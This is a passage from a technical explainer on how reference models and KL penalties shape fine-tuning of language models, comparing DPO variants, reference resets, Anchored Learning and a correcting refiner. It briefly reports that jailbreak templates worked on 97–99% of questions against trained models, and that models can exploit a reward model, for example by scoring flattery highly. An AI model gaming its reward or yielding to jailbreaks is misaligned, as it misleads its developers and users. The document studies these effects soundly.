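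Cha and Cho also report higher rewards from training first in language models with 360 million and 135 million weights. This is weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because the target was text to which a low-temperature copy of the larger model gave high probability, and low temperatures favour common text. In both experiments, the narrow model was smaller and was both the starting model and the reference. The results are therefore good evidence that a narrow model is a bad starting point, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from the penalty.

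### Replies that earn the same reward

When two replies earn the same reward, training keeps their relative probabilities the same as in the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues show that this holds for every value of the KL penalty weight β, and under forward KL as well as reverse KL. Training therefore preserves even habits that the developer dislikes but hasn't accounted for in the reward. For example, a lab might give every refusal a reward of 1, starting from a reference model that rarely refuses and whose refusals are curt 99 times in 100 and include an explanation once. Training can make the model refuse every time, but 99 in 100 refusals will still be curt.

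GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer and 0 for anything else. Across a range of penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually 1, which the model had favoured before training.

The equal-reward rule explains why 2 didn't catch up, but not why it disappeared, since the optimum would have kept 2 at its original odds. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to maximising average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning to succeed. If that's right, the reference gave 1 its initial advantage, but the penalty opposed the loss of 2.

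When the rarer reply has the higher reward, β determines which reply is more likely after training. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, the reference gave a good reply a probability of about 1.7% and a better one about 0.26%, with rewards of 0.75 and 1. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β ≈ 0.132, and in the simulation the better reply became the more likely one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

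Their remedy leaves the reference alone and changes the reward. Among replies that score above some threshold, they find the one that the reference considers most likely, z, and give every good reply y the reward

r(z) + β · log( π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) )

At β = 0.1, a good reply with a reference probability of 0.001 receives about 0.68 more reward than one with a probability of 0.9. The bonus exactly cancels the reference's preferences among good replies and leaves its other preferences unchanged. With the bonus, many runs on the 1-or-2 task gave both answers almost equally often. But only replies that appear in a training batch can receive it, so it doesn't help with the sampling trap.

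A developer can also want to preserve the old model's relative probabilities. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues make this an explicit goal, with a target distribution that removes incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones. This seems sensible for mathematics, where a developer rarely has a reason to prefer an unusual proof. It is a poor target for conversational style if the old model's correct answers tend to be flattering, but then a reward that scores flattering and plain answers equally is at least as much at fault.

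### A few tokens that decide the reply

A change in behaviour can depend on a few tokens. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud studied this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025), using a small GPT-2 model with 85 million weights. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it sums with eight-digit numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 98.9% of sums with two seven-digit numbers, 48.8% with two eight-digit numbers, and none with two nine-digit numbers.

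Vassoyan and colleagues could usually trace a failure to a few characters where the model copied a number from one line to the next. For instance, it would close the bracket after the seventh digit instead of writing a comma and the eighth digit. It never recovered from such a mistake. They call these characters critical tokens, and found that the model's predictions were less certain there than elsewhere. On a scale where 1 means complete certainty and 0 means all tokens are equally likely, critical tokens scored 0.13 below the average of the others. For a model trained on numbers of up to three digits, the gap was 0.33.

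When a model was trained with an ordinary KL penalty against the pretrained model, its probability of writing the right character often rose and then fell back to about where it began. Vassoyan and colleagues think the penalty probably caused this. When they relaxed it at tokens where the pretrained model was unsure, the probability stayed high and the model learned eight-digit addition significantly better. In a follow-up with nine random seeds, the improvement was slight and the error margins were wide.

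Their penalty was also very strong, with a coefficient of 5 against a maximum reward of 1. If the coefficient worked exactly like β in the standard objective, the optimal policy could raise the odds of a correct answer by at most a factor of exp(1/5), or about 1.22. Implementations scale the penalty differently, so this comparison is rough, but the experiment provides little evidence about the much weaker penalties most developers use.

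It does show that nearly all the penalty for a change can fall on a few tokens. Refusals are probably similar, since the opening words of a reply often determine whether the model will help. But the voice-cloning model, unlike the adding model, is confident when it makes the wrong choice. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which relies on the old model being unsure, does not deal with overconfidence.

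*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examines overconfidence separately from error. Its reference was a policy that chose actions from a bell curve. The experiment fixed the centre of the curve at actions that earned 60% of the best possible performance and varied only the width. As the width shrank towards zero, the penalty and the gradients exploded, training became unstable, and learning slowed or stopped. For a bell curve of width σ, the penalty for moving the average action a distance d from the centre includes the term d²/(2σ²), so halving the width quadruples that term. In a language model the penalty grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of a reply's rarity under the reference, but greater confidence in the old reply still increases the penalty for a new one.

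### Why DPO's updates can fade too soon

In DPO, the reference affects how strongly each pair of replies changes the model. For each pair, define the margin as the log-probability of the preferred reply minus that of the rejected one. Call it Δ_θ for the model in training and Δ_ref for the reference. A negative margin means that the model finds the rejected reply more likely. The gradient for the pair is proportional to a weight between 0 and 1:

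weight = σ( −β (Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

The weight depends on how far the model has improved on the reference, not on whether the model now ranks the two replies correctly. If the reference strongly prefers the rejected reply, the model can improve a lot and still prefer it too. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. They give the example of β = 1, a reference margin of −3 and a model margin of −1. The table adds other stages of training on the same pair, and its last column leaves out the reference by setting the reference margin to zero.

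| Model's margin | Odds of the preferred reply against the rejected one | Weight with the reference | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (start) | 1 to 20 | 0.500 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 1 to 2.7 | 0.119 | 0.731 |
| 0 | even | 0.047 | 0.500 |
| +1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.018 | 0.269 |

At a margin of −1, the model still assigns the rejected reply nearly three times the probability of the preferred one, yet the weight has dropped to less than a quarter of its initial value. Without the reference, the weight at this margin would be six times as large.

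The weights depend on the product of β and the margins. DPO runs typically use a β of 0.1 or less, and at 0.1 the same two margins would give nearly equal weights of 0.45 and 0.52. But a margin adds up over every token in a reply, so long replies can have much larger margins. At β = 0.1, margins of −30 and −10 produce exactly the weights in the example.

If everyone agrees about a pair, the weight never quite reaches zero, and enough training would eventually put the replies in the right order. If people disagree, the wrong order can be the optimum. Suppose 80% of people prefer one reply. The loss is then lowest at a margin of

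Δ_ref + (1/β) · ln(0.8/0.2)

which at β = 1 is −3 + 1.39 = −1.61. The fully trained model still favours the reply that most people rejected. From a Bayesian point of view nothing has gone wrong, because a confident prior has outweighed modest evidence. The term "premature satisfaction" assumes that the people's ranking ought to win.

Yuan and colleagues measured how often a reference model assigns a higher probability to the rejected reply than to the preferred one in UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. They tested three versions of Llama-3-8B. The strongest had already been through preference training with a method that uses no reference, and it still did this in about 45% of pairs. That figure probably overstates the problem, partly because they compared the probabilities of whole replies, which fall with every extra token. A preferred reply can therefore get the lower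 probability just because it is longer. In other pairs, the label may be wrong and the reference's ranking right.

To see how much the effect matters, Yuan and colleagues trained two models from the same SFT checkpoint with identical settings. One used ordinary DPO, and the other treated the reference as neutral whenever it favoured the rejected reply. The ordinary DPO model gave the preferred reply the higher probability on 55.9% of held-out pairs, and the modified one did so on 60.4%. This is a real gain from a small change, but about 40% of pairs remained in the wrong order, so the reference explains only a small part of DPO's errors. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their change may amplify mistakes in the labels, since it overrides the reference even where the reference is correct.

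When the starting model and the reference are the same, their margins are equal and every pair begins with a weight of 0.5. Cha and Cho suggest that the gradient can vanish before the model has learned anything about a pair, if the reference almost never gives the preferred reply, but this is too pessimistic for ordinary training. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) make this correction in their own analysis in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, and place the loss of gradient later, as the model moves away from the reference. The gradient can still be lost early if a previous round has moved the model and the developer keeps using the original reference. In Yuan and colleagues' example, a second round that began at a margin of −1 would start with a weight of 0.119.

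### Returning to the original model in every round

Developers usually copy the reference just before each round of fine-tuning, so it stays fixed within a round and changes between rounds. But a lab may have reasons to use an older reference. For example, it may want every later model to stay close to its first chat model if that is the one it has tested most thoroughly.

Let π₀ be the original model and r_k the reward in round k. If every round uses π₀ as the reference, the optimum after round k is

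π_k ∝ π₀ · exp( r_k / β )

where ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one". The rewards from earlier rounds don't appear. It makes no difference that round k began from the previous round's model, because the optimum depends on the reference and not on the starting model. If each round instead uses the previous round's model as the reference, then

π_k ∝ π_{k−1} · exp( r_k / β ) ∝ π₀ · exp( (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k) / β )

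and all the rewards count. Li, Yan and colleagues derive this second result for vision-language models trained in stages.

If the model that flatters in nine replies out of ten gets an extra reward of 1 for plain replies in round 1, with β = 0.5, the odds of a plain reply rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The odds start at 1:9, so the share of plain replies goes from 10% to 45%. Round 2 then rewards shorter replies, whether or not they flatter. The optimum for round 2 puts plain replies back at 10% if the reference is the original model, but keeps them at 45% if it is the round 1 model.

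The derivation assumes that each round of training reaches the optimum, that β stays the same, and that each round's prompts cover the behaviour in question. If round 2 has no prompts that would elicit flattery, neither the reward nor the penalty acts directly on what round 1 taught, and the change may survive. Stopping round 2 early can also preserve some of it. A developer can avoid the loss entirely by including the old rewards in the new round, if they still have them.

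A drawback of the moving reference is that repeating a reward counts the same evidence twice, along with any errors in it. By the same formula, if round 2 repeats round 1's reward, the share of plain replies rises to 86%, exactly as if the developer had run a single round with β halved. With the original reference, the share stays at 45% however many times the developer repeats the round.

Some experimental evidence suggests that updating the reference helps. Li, Yan and colleagues trained LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images, on preference pairs in three stages from easy to hard. When they updated the reference after each stage, 21 of 300 test answers described objects that weren't in the picture, compared with 29 when they kept the original reference. On a second test with 96 questions, answers with hallucinations fell from 36 to 31. When the training examples weren't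 sorted by difficulty, the count on the first test was 27 whether or not they updated the reference. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The stages also all taught the same skill, so the experiment doesn't test whether later training on a different skill would undo earlier training.

The same issue arises when a developer penalises changes to the weights. As an illustration, take a model with a single weight w. Each round's data pull it towards 1, and a penalty with a stiffness of 4 pulls it towards a centre c:

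L(w) = ½ (w − 1)² + (4/2) (w − c)²

The minimum is at w = (1 + 4c)/5. The developer can keep the centre c at 0 or move it to the latest result after each round. Full Bayesian updating moves the centre and also raises the stiffness by 1 after each round, because the prior rests on more evidence.

| After round | Centre fixed at 0 | Centre moved each round | Full Bayesian updating |
|---|---|---|---|
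| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.429 |

With a fixed centre, the weight stays at 0.2 in the second and third rounds. Moving the centre lets the model keep learning, but slightly faster than the evidence justifies, because the penalty doesn't get stronger with each round. The Bayesian column applies only if every round brings new, independent data. If the developer used the same data each time, the weight should stay at 0.2, as it does with the fixed centre. A real network has billions of interacting weights, so only the direction of these differences carries over, not their size.

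The options differ more when the rounds conflict. Suppose the second round pulls towards −1 instead of 1. The fixed centre gives −0.2, the same as if the first round had never happened. Bayesian updating gives 0 because it weights the two rounds equally. The moved centre gives −0.04, which slightly favours the newer round.

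## The case for a reference that moves or applies only sometimes

In the example with a single weight, the developer moved the centre of the penalty once per round. Some researchers move the reference more often, every few hundred training steps or after every step. The penalty then limits how fast the model changes, but not how far it can end up from where it began. Other researchers keep the reference fixed but switch it off on examples where it favours the wrong reply. Both groups accept that a reference stabilises training, but they think the old model is a good guide only to behaviour close to its own.

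Most experiments supporting this view measure how well a model learns the new target. Of the methods below, only Anchored Learning aims mainly to reduce forgetting.

### Updating the reference during DPO

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, let the reference inside the DPO loss follow the model. They call the method trust-region DPO and update the reference in one of two ways. A soft update happens at every training step and blends the two sets of weights:

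new reference = α · current model + (1 − α) · old reference

A hard update keeps the reference fixed for τ steps and then replaces it with a copy of the current model. With α = 0, the soft update is ordinary DPO.

Gorbatovski and colleagues designed the method to counter a common failure of DPO. The loss falls whenever the gap between the preferred and the rejected reply widens, even if both replies become less likely. In practice both usually do, and the lost probability goes to replies that appear nowhere in the data. As the gap widens, the gradient weight w of each pair shrinks from 0.5 towards zero. The loss also flattens, because part of its curvature is proportional to w(1 − w), which drops from 0.25 at w = 0.5 to about 0.02 at w = 0.02. They suspect that this flattening makes the fall in both probabilities hard to reverse once it has started. A hard update makes the model and the reference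 identical again, which returns every weight to 0.5.

The first test of trust-region DPO used a tiny network that chooses among nine possible sequences, with a single preference pair as training data. On average over 100 runs, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the pair. Both versions of trust-region DPO moved probability from those sequences to the preferred one.

Results on language models were mixed at first. Gorbatovski and colleagues used trust-region DPO to train Pythia models with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion weights on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from SFT checkpoints. GPT-4 compared their outputs with those of models trained by ordinary DPO, on 500 prompts per task. With soft updates (α = 0.6) or hard updates (τ = 512), trust-region DPO won eight of the twelve comparisons and lost four. Its highest win rate was 49.4%, against 41.0% losses, for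 hard updates on summaries with the 6.9-billion-weight model. With soft updates, the same model won 40.0% of the time on summaries and lost 47.8%.

The hard-update result is a little puzzling. If a step is one batch of 128 pairs, a pass over the summary data takes about 573 steps, so an update every 512 steps happens only once. By then the learning rate has dropped to roughly an eighth of its peak and little training remains for the new reference to influence, so some of the lead may be chance.

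The gains were larger and steadier with Llama 3 (8 billion weights), trained on the UltraFeedback preference pairs with α = 0.8 or τ = 32. The scores below are length-corrected win rates from AlpacaEval 2, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's replies with its own.

| Starting model | DPO | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Llama 3 after one round of SFT | 18.2% | 27.3% | 27.7% |
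| Meta's own chat model | 40.3% | 43.5% | 42.8% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from earlier work, which could have exaggerated trust-region DPO's advantage. But Yuan and colleagues later used trust-region DPO as a baseline for their own method and also found gains over DPO, from 24.3% to 31.8% and from 40.9% to 46.7%. The moving reference doesn't seem to have reduced general ability. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Llama models trained with DPO and with trust-region DPO had averages within half a point of each other.

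A moving reference loosens the tie to the original model, so a smaller β with a fixed reference might work just as well. To check, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the smallest Pythia model at several values of β and plotted GPT-4's ratings of its replies to 150 provocative prompts against its KL divergence from the original SFT model. DPO and trust-region DPO scored about the same close to the original model. Further away, DPO's ratings began to fall earlier, and trust-region DPO reached a higher peak. At one matched divergence (β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.03 for trust-region DPO), the trust-region model gave higher probability to both the preferred and the rejected replies in the data. It had apparently lost less probability to replies outside the data, as the theory predicts.

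The method is sensitive to how often the reference moves. On dialogue with the smallest model, hard updates every 64 steps lost to DPO by 51.0% to 29.6%. The same schedule applied to KTO, a related method that learns from ratings of single responses instead of pairs, lost to ordinary KTO by 88.0% to 2.6%. Training became unstable with α = 0.9 or τ below 16. The best interval was 512 steps or more in one setting and 32 in another, so developers have to search for it.

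Soft updates also move the reference quickly. At α = 0.6, the original model's share of the reference after five steps is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. From then on, the reference is close to a copy of the current model. The weight of every pair therefore stays near 0.5, even for pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and nothing in the loss stops the model from drifting. Only the learning rate and the length of the run limit the total change. Trust-region DPO did not improve resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. In one test, the most effective jailbreak template worked on 97% of questions with DPO and on 98% or 99% with a moving reference.

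### Resetting the reference in long reinforcement learning runs

A fixed reference can cause more trouble the longer training lasts. In *Scaling Up RL*, a follow-up to the same NVIDIA group's ProRL, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model for about 16,000 GPU hours. The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training data covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, and a program could check every answer.

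They kept a KL penalty even though many developers of reasoning models had dropped it. They thought dropping it made most sense for a raw pretrained model, whereas their starting model already reasoned coherently, so staying near it had some value. In a separate test, training without the penalty led to entropy collapse, in which the model settles early on a narrow set of replies and stops exploring. A penalty with β = 0.0001 reduced the collapse.

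Liu and colleagues found that the KL term could increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the updates as training went on. One likely reason is that their method, GRPO, rescales the rewards for each prompt to a standard deviation of 1, so the reward term stays about the same size while the divergence from a fixed reference grows.

That alone hardly explains how such a small β could matter. By the closed-form rule, an extra reward of 1 at β = 0.0001 multiplies a reply's odds by e¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so the penalty barely restricts the optimum. The way they estimate KL divergence may be part of the answer. For each sampled reply, they compute

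u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref / π

Developers usually apply this formula token by token. If the trained model samples a token that is 10,000 times as probable under the reference, the estimate is close to 10,000. Multiplied by β, that adds about 1 to the loss, as much as a typical reward. A few such tokens could dominate a batch's loss, and Liu and colleagues did see sudden spikes in KL divergence.

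Their remedy was a hard reset. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they copied the current model into the reference, which brought the KL divergence back to zero. They also cleared the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, which help set the size and direction of each step.

Training took eight runs in all. It became unstable near the end of the first, and when they extended that run, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. They reset the reference and resumed with the same settings, and validation scores kept rising. This is their cleanest evidence for resetting, because the later runs combined resets with other changes. They added instruction-following data in the third run, then penalized replies that never ended, then doubled the number of sampled replies per prompt, and finally lengthened the context window. By the end, average scores had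 risen by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came only from better formatting, since the starting model often put correct answers in the wrong kind of tags.

Because Liu and colleagues always reset the reference and the optimiser together, they can't say which one restored progress. A bad optimiser state could explain a sudden collapse on its own. The resets let the model keep learning, but the experiment doesn't show what it forgot, because the benchmarks cover only the kinds of task it was trained on.

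### Moving towards a separately fine-tuned model

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, reverse the usual roles. In their method, Anchored Learning, the frozen model is the destination. They first fine-tune a copy of the starting model on the new task in the ordinary way and freeze the result, p_sft. Then they return to the starting model and move it towards p_sft in stages. At stage t they build a target q, the anchor, between the current model p_t and p_sft. The simpler way is to average the probabilities:

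q = (1 − α) · p_t + α · p_sft

Alternatively, they average the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

q = softmax( (1 − α) · z_t + α · z_sft )

where z_t and z_sft are the two models' logits. They train the current model to match q by minimising KL(q ‖ p) on the new task's data, and the result becomes p_{t+1}. By default they use logits, α = 0.5, and five stages with five passes over the data in each. They need no old data and no reward.

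For the first kind of average, they prove that each target stays within a set distance of the current model:

KL(q ‖ p_t) ≤ α · KL(p_sft ‖ p_t)

KL divergence is convex in its first argument, which means that the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts. One part of the mixture is p_t itself, whose divergence from p_t is zero, and that leaves only the term on the right. For logits, the anchor is the distribution that minimises

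(1− α) · KL(q ‖ p_t) + α · KL(q ‖ p_sft)

The anchor must therefore score at least as well on this sum as p_t does. Comparing the two gives

KL(q ‖ p_t) ≤ α/(1 − α) · KL(p_t ‖ p_sft)

As an illustration, suppose the voice-cloning model refuses one request in a thousand and a fine-tuned copy refuses 99%. Treating refusing and answering as the only two options, and assuming that the model matches every target exactly, α = 0.5 gives these refusal rates:

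| After stage | Averaging probabilities | Averaging logits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 24% |
| 2 | 74% | 85% |
| 3 | 87% | 96% |
| 4 | 93% | 98% |
| 5 | 96% | 99% |

Wang and colleagues describe the stages as local steps, but the first one here is large. With averaged probabilities, the first target has a KL divergence of about 2.7 from the starting model, and the bound would have allowed 3.4. The bounds also apply only to the new task's prompts, so they don't limit how the model changes on other prompts, where forgetting happens.

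Wang and colleagues tested the method on chat-trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion weights each. The new tasks were iGSM (synthetic school mathematics), MedCalc (medical calculations) and IFEval (following exact instructions). Each cell below gives Qwen's accuracy on the new task, followed by its average score on six general benchmarks of knowledge, coding and arithmetic.

| Method | iGSM | MedCalc | IFEval |
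|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 18 / 57 | 13 / 57 | 40 / 57 |
| Ordinary SFT | 100 / 2 | 57 / 3 | 69 / 52 |
| SFT at a tenth of the learning rate | 93 / 50 | 54 / 48 | 45 / 55 |
| SFT with a fixed KL penalty | 61 / 12 | 36 / 9 | 50 / 52 |
| Anchored Learning | 94 / 53 | 56 / 51 | 65 / 54 |

Ordinary SFT on two of the three tasks nearly destroyed the model's general abilities. With Anchored Learning, the model learned almost as much and kept most of those abilities. Lowering the learning rate also worked well on the two mathematical tasks, but on IFEval the model achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

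The fixed penalty looks terrible in this comparison, which matters most for the case against a fixed reference, but the evidence is weak. Wang and colleagues ran the penalty only at a strength of 0.2, so they measured a single point on the trade-off between learning and forgetting. Riemer and colleagues had found a fixed penalty that removed most of the forgetting in other Qwen 2.5 chat models, although they trained LoRA adapters rather than all the weights. The penalised model also forgot much more than an unpenalised one trained at a lower learning rate, which is odd. The higher learning rate may have caused the forgetting, and a comparison at the lower rate would show whether the penalty helps there. The published figures may also contain an error. On MedCalc, the fixed-penalty results for Qwen and Llama agree to three decimal places on four non-zero scores, including the MedCalc score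 itself, which is very unlikely for two different models.

#### Why the destination doesn't determine the result

There is a puzzle in the theory behind Anchored Learning. If the model matched every target exactly, averaging probabilities would give

p_t = (1 − α)ᵗ · p_start + ( 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ ) · p_sft

Wang and colleagues see an advantage in the model converging on the fine-tuned one, whereas a fixed penalty holds it at a permanent compromise. But the fine-tuned model lost nearly all its general abilities. With α = 0.5 and five stages, the starting model's share is only 1/32, or about 3%. Averaging logits also shrinks the remaining gap in logits to 1/32 of its original size. These figures alone don't explain why the result forgets less than ordinary SFT.

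If the model matches its targets exactly, stopping early can't fully explain why it kept its old abilities, since 3% of the old model is too little to preserve much. The model might instead have failed to match its targets. That could account for some of the result on iGSM for Qwen, which reached 94% with Anchored Learning and 100% with ordinary SFT. But it doesn't fit the results for Llama, which scored 99.4% on iGSM with Anchored Learning and 100% with ordinary SFT. Llama's general average was 43 at the start, 44 after Anchored Learning and 3 after ordinary SFT. On MedCalc, Anchored Learning scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model it was imitating. These scores show that poor learning doesn't explain why the old abilities survived, but accuracy is a coarse measure of matching, because two models can give the same answers with different probabilities.

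The path the model takes during training is the likelier explanation, because the convergence result covers only prompts from the new task. Many settings of the weights produce the same outputs on those prompts but behave differently on everything else. A model that approaches its target through a series of softer targets can end up at a setting closer to where it began. The targets are softer because an anchor preserves some of the current model's uncertainty, whereas ordinary SFT pushes the probability of each correct token towards 100%.

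Other results from Wang and colleagues fit this explanation. When they varied the number of stages and the number of passes in each, accuracy on MedCalc soon levelled off, but general performance rose and fell irregularly. Some schedules led to much more forgetting than others with the same accuracy on the task. This also makes the method harder to use, because users can't detect a bad schedule from the new task's score and have to test the old abilities separately.

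Training Qwen on the three tasks in turn widened the anchored model's advantage over SFT at the lower learning rate. After the last round, the anchored model still scored 70% on iGSM and 30% on MedCalc, the second task, compared with 33% and 16% for SFT. Their general averages were both about 52. Even so, the anchored model had lost more than 20 points on MedCalc in a single round. The method also takes about 1.5 to 2 times as long to train as ordinary SFT, and it needs the fine-tuned copy as well.

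### Ignoring the reference where it prefers the rejected reply

A reference can also be right about some pairs and wrong about others. Yuan and colleagues therefore keep the reference fixed and change how DPO uses it. Premature satisfaction, the early fading of DPO's updates, occurs only when the reference gives the rejected reply a higher probability than the preferred one, which makes its margin Δ_ref negative. Their method, Hybrid DPO, replaces that margin with zero:

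loss = −log σ( β · ( Δ_θ − max(0, Δ_ref) ) )

In the example of premature satisfaction, the change raises the gradient weight from 0.119 to 0.731. If the reference's margin is positive, the loss is exactly DPO's. The change also moves the optimum when people disagree. In the case where 80% of them prefer one reply, the best margin rises from −1.61 to ln 4 (about 1.39), so the optimum now favors the reply that most people prefer.

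When GPT-4 compared replies from the two models, which were trained with identical settings, it chose the Hybrid DPO model's 55.9% of the time. The change added no measurable training time, and both runs took a little over seven hours. In their main comparison, Yuan and colleagues trained four models on UltraFeedback. The figures for this comparison are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. SimPO uses no reference.

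| Model | DPO | SimPO | Trust-region DPO | Hybrid DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B chat model | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B chat model | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

These scores overstate the effect of the one-line change because the full method also uses a better reference and requires an extra margin of 10 on every pair. The better reference is a model of the same family that has already been trained on preferences with SimPO. On the two Llama models, the full method beat DPO by 8.9 points on average across raw and length-corrected win rates. Without the two additions, the lead fell to 4.7 points. Nearly all of that drop came from losing the better reference, which tends to support the view that a fixed reference is fine as long as it is a good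 one.

Hybrid DPO also ignores the reference on pairs where the reference's margin is negative only because of the preferred reply's length, and on pairs where the label is wrong. For the lab with the voice-cloning problem, ignoring the reference is right on the requests it wants to change, since the old model strongly prefers the wrong reply there. But on a mislabelled pair, such as one about medication doses, ignoring the reference would remove a useful check.

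### Using the starting model to correct replies

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replace the KL penalty with corrections written by the starting model. During training, the current model answers a question with reply a. A frozen copy of the starting model, the refiner, receives the question and the reply, with instructions to repeat good text exactly and fix errors with as few changes as possible. For code, it also receives the reply's reward. If the corrected reply a′ earns a higher reward than a, the training loss gains the term

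−η · Σ log π( next token of a′ | question and a′ so far )

where η sets the strength. This is an SFT loss, with the corrected reply as the demonstration. If the correction earns no more than the original, Ma and colleagues discard it and the term is zero. As the trained model improves, the refiner finds fewer errors that it can fix, and the constraint fades.

The approach depends on correction being easier than writing from scratch. When asked whether a tortoise or a hare is faster in real life, both the starting model and the trained model said the tortoise, presumably because of the fable. When asked to refine that answer, the starting model changed it to the hare. Refinement was less useful on a question about fungi that can live in outer space. The trained model named a species of honey mushroom and said it had been found in space debris, a claim that appears to be invented, and the starting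 model repeated the reply word for word.

Ma and colleagues compared the refiner against a fixed KL penalty and against no constraint, using PPO on Llama 3.2 Instruct, a chat-trained model with 3 billion weights. One set of runs used 179,000 general prompts, with rewards from a reward model. The other used 5,000 programming problems from the APPS benchmark, with rewards based on whether the code ran and passed its tests. In both sets, reward and KL divergence levelled off early with the fixed penalty. Without a constraint, reward rose at first and then collapsed as KL divergence shot up. With the refiner, both kept rising until the end of the run.

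The conditions favoured this outcome. Ma and colleagues raised the learning rate until the fixed-penalty run began to collapse, then adjusted its penalty until training was stable again. They wanted to study a model that had to move far from its reference, which a fixed penalty is bound to hinder. At a lower learning rate, the unconstrained run might not have collapsed.

The dialogue result is also weak because its only measure of quality is the reward model that the training was maximising. The score kept rising as the model moved steadily away from its starting point, but Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern when a model was exploiting its reward, and in their experiments true quality was falling by then. The refiner might prevent this by repairing bad replies, but not reliably, because the same reward model determines which repairs count. If that reward model gives flattery high scores,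 a correction that removes flattery will score lower and drop out. People, or at least a different judge, would have to compare the conversations to establish whether they had improved.

The evidence from code is better. Ma and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the APPS problems and tested it on four other benchmarks. Its average score rose from 25.2% to 29.3% with DAPO, a recent reinforcement learning method, and to 33.0% with DAPO plus the refiner. They report a gain of 30.8%, which is relative to the model's score before this training. The refiner itself added 3.7 points and lengthened training by 48%, from 17.8 hours to 26.3.

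The model doesn't train on corrections that leave the reward unchanged, so the refiner can't protect behaviour that the reward doesn't measure. A KL penalty preserves such behaviour because replies with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference. Suppose that training on code gradually makes a model's explanations curt, and the reward depends only on whether the code passes its tests. The refiner could restore the friendlier wording every time, but the model would never train on those corrections because they wouldn't improve the score.

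## The case for dropping the penalty and training on the model's own outputs

The methods described so far all use a second model during training, as a reference, a target or a source of corrections. A third group of researchers thinks this is mostly unnecessary if the model learns from text it wrote itself. In their view, SFT causes forgetting because it trains the model on text written by others, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning causes little forgetting even without a KL penalty.

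### Reinforcement learning against imitation

The best-known evidence is in *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the chat-trained Qwen 2.5 Instruct (3 billion weights) separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and choosing the right software tool for a request. For each task, they compared SFT with GRPO on the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics demonstrations for SFT, and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry ones. In GRPO, correct answers earned a reward of 1 and all others 0, with no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting on six benchmarks covering common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. In a fourth experiment, they trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in a simulator and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

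With reinforcement learning, scores on old tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose. Models trained with SFT reached similar accuracy only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated SFT on the chemistry questions with larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights. These started from higher scores but still lost old abilities as they learned the new task.

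They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting regardless of training method. This required hundreds of runs, so they built a toy task. A three-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. For the digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so the network could label a 4 as 0 or 8. They then trained it further on the digits alone and tested it on the clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each quantity explained when fitted with a quadratic curve.

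| Change from the starting network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs on the new task | 0.80 |
| Internal activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Runs with SFT and with reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. In the language models, forward KL gave a weaker but still substantial R² of 0.71. A developer can calculate forward KL without any old data, so it would be a convenient warning sign of forgetting.

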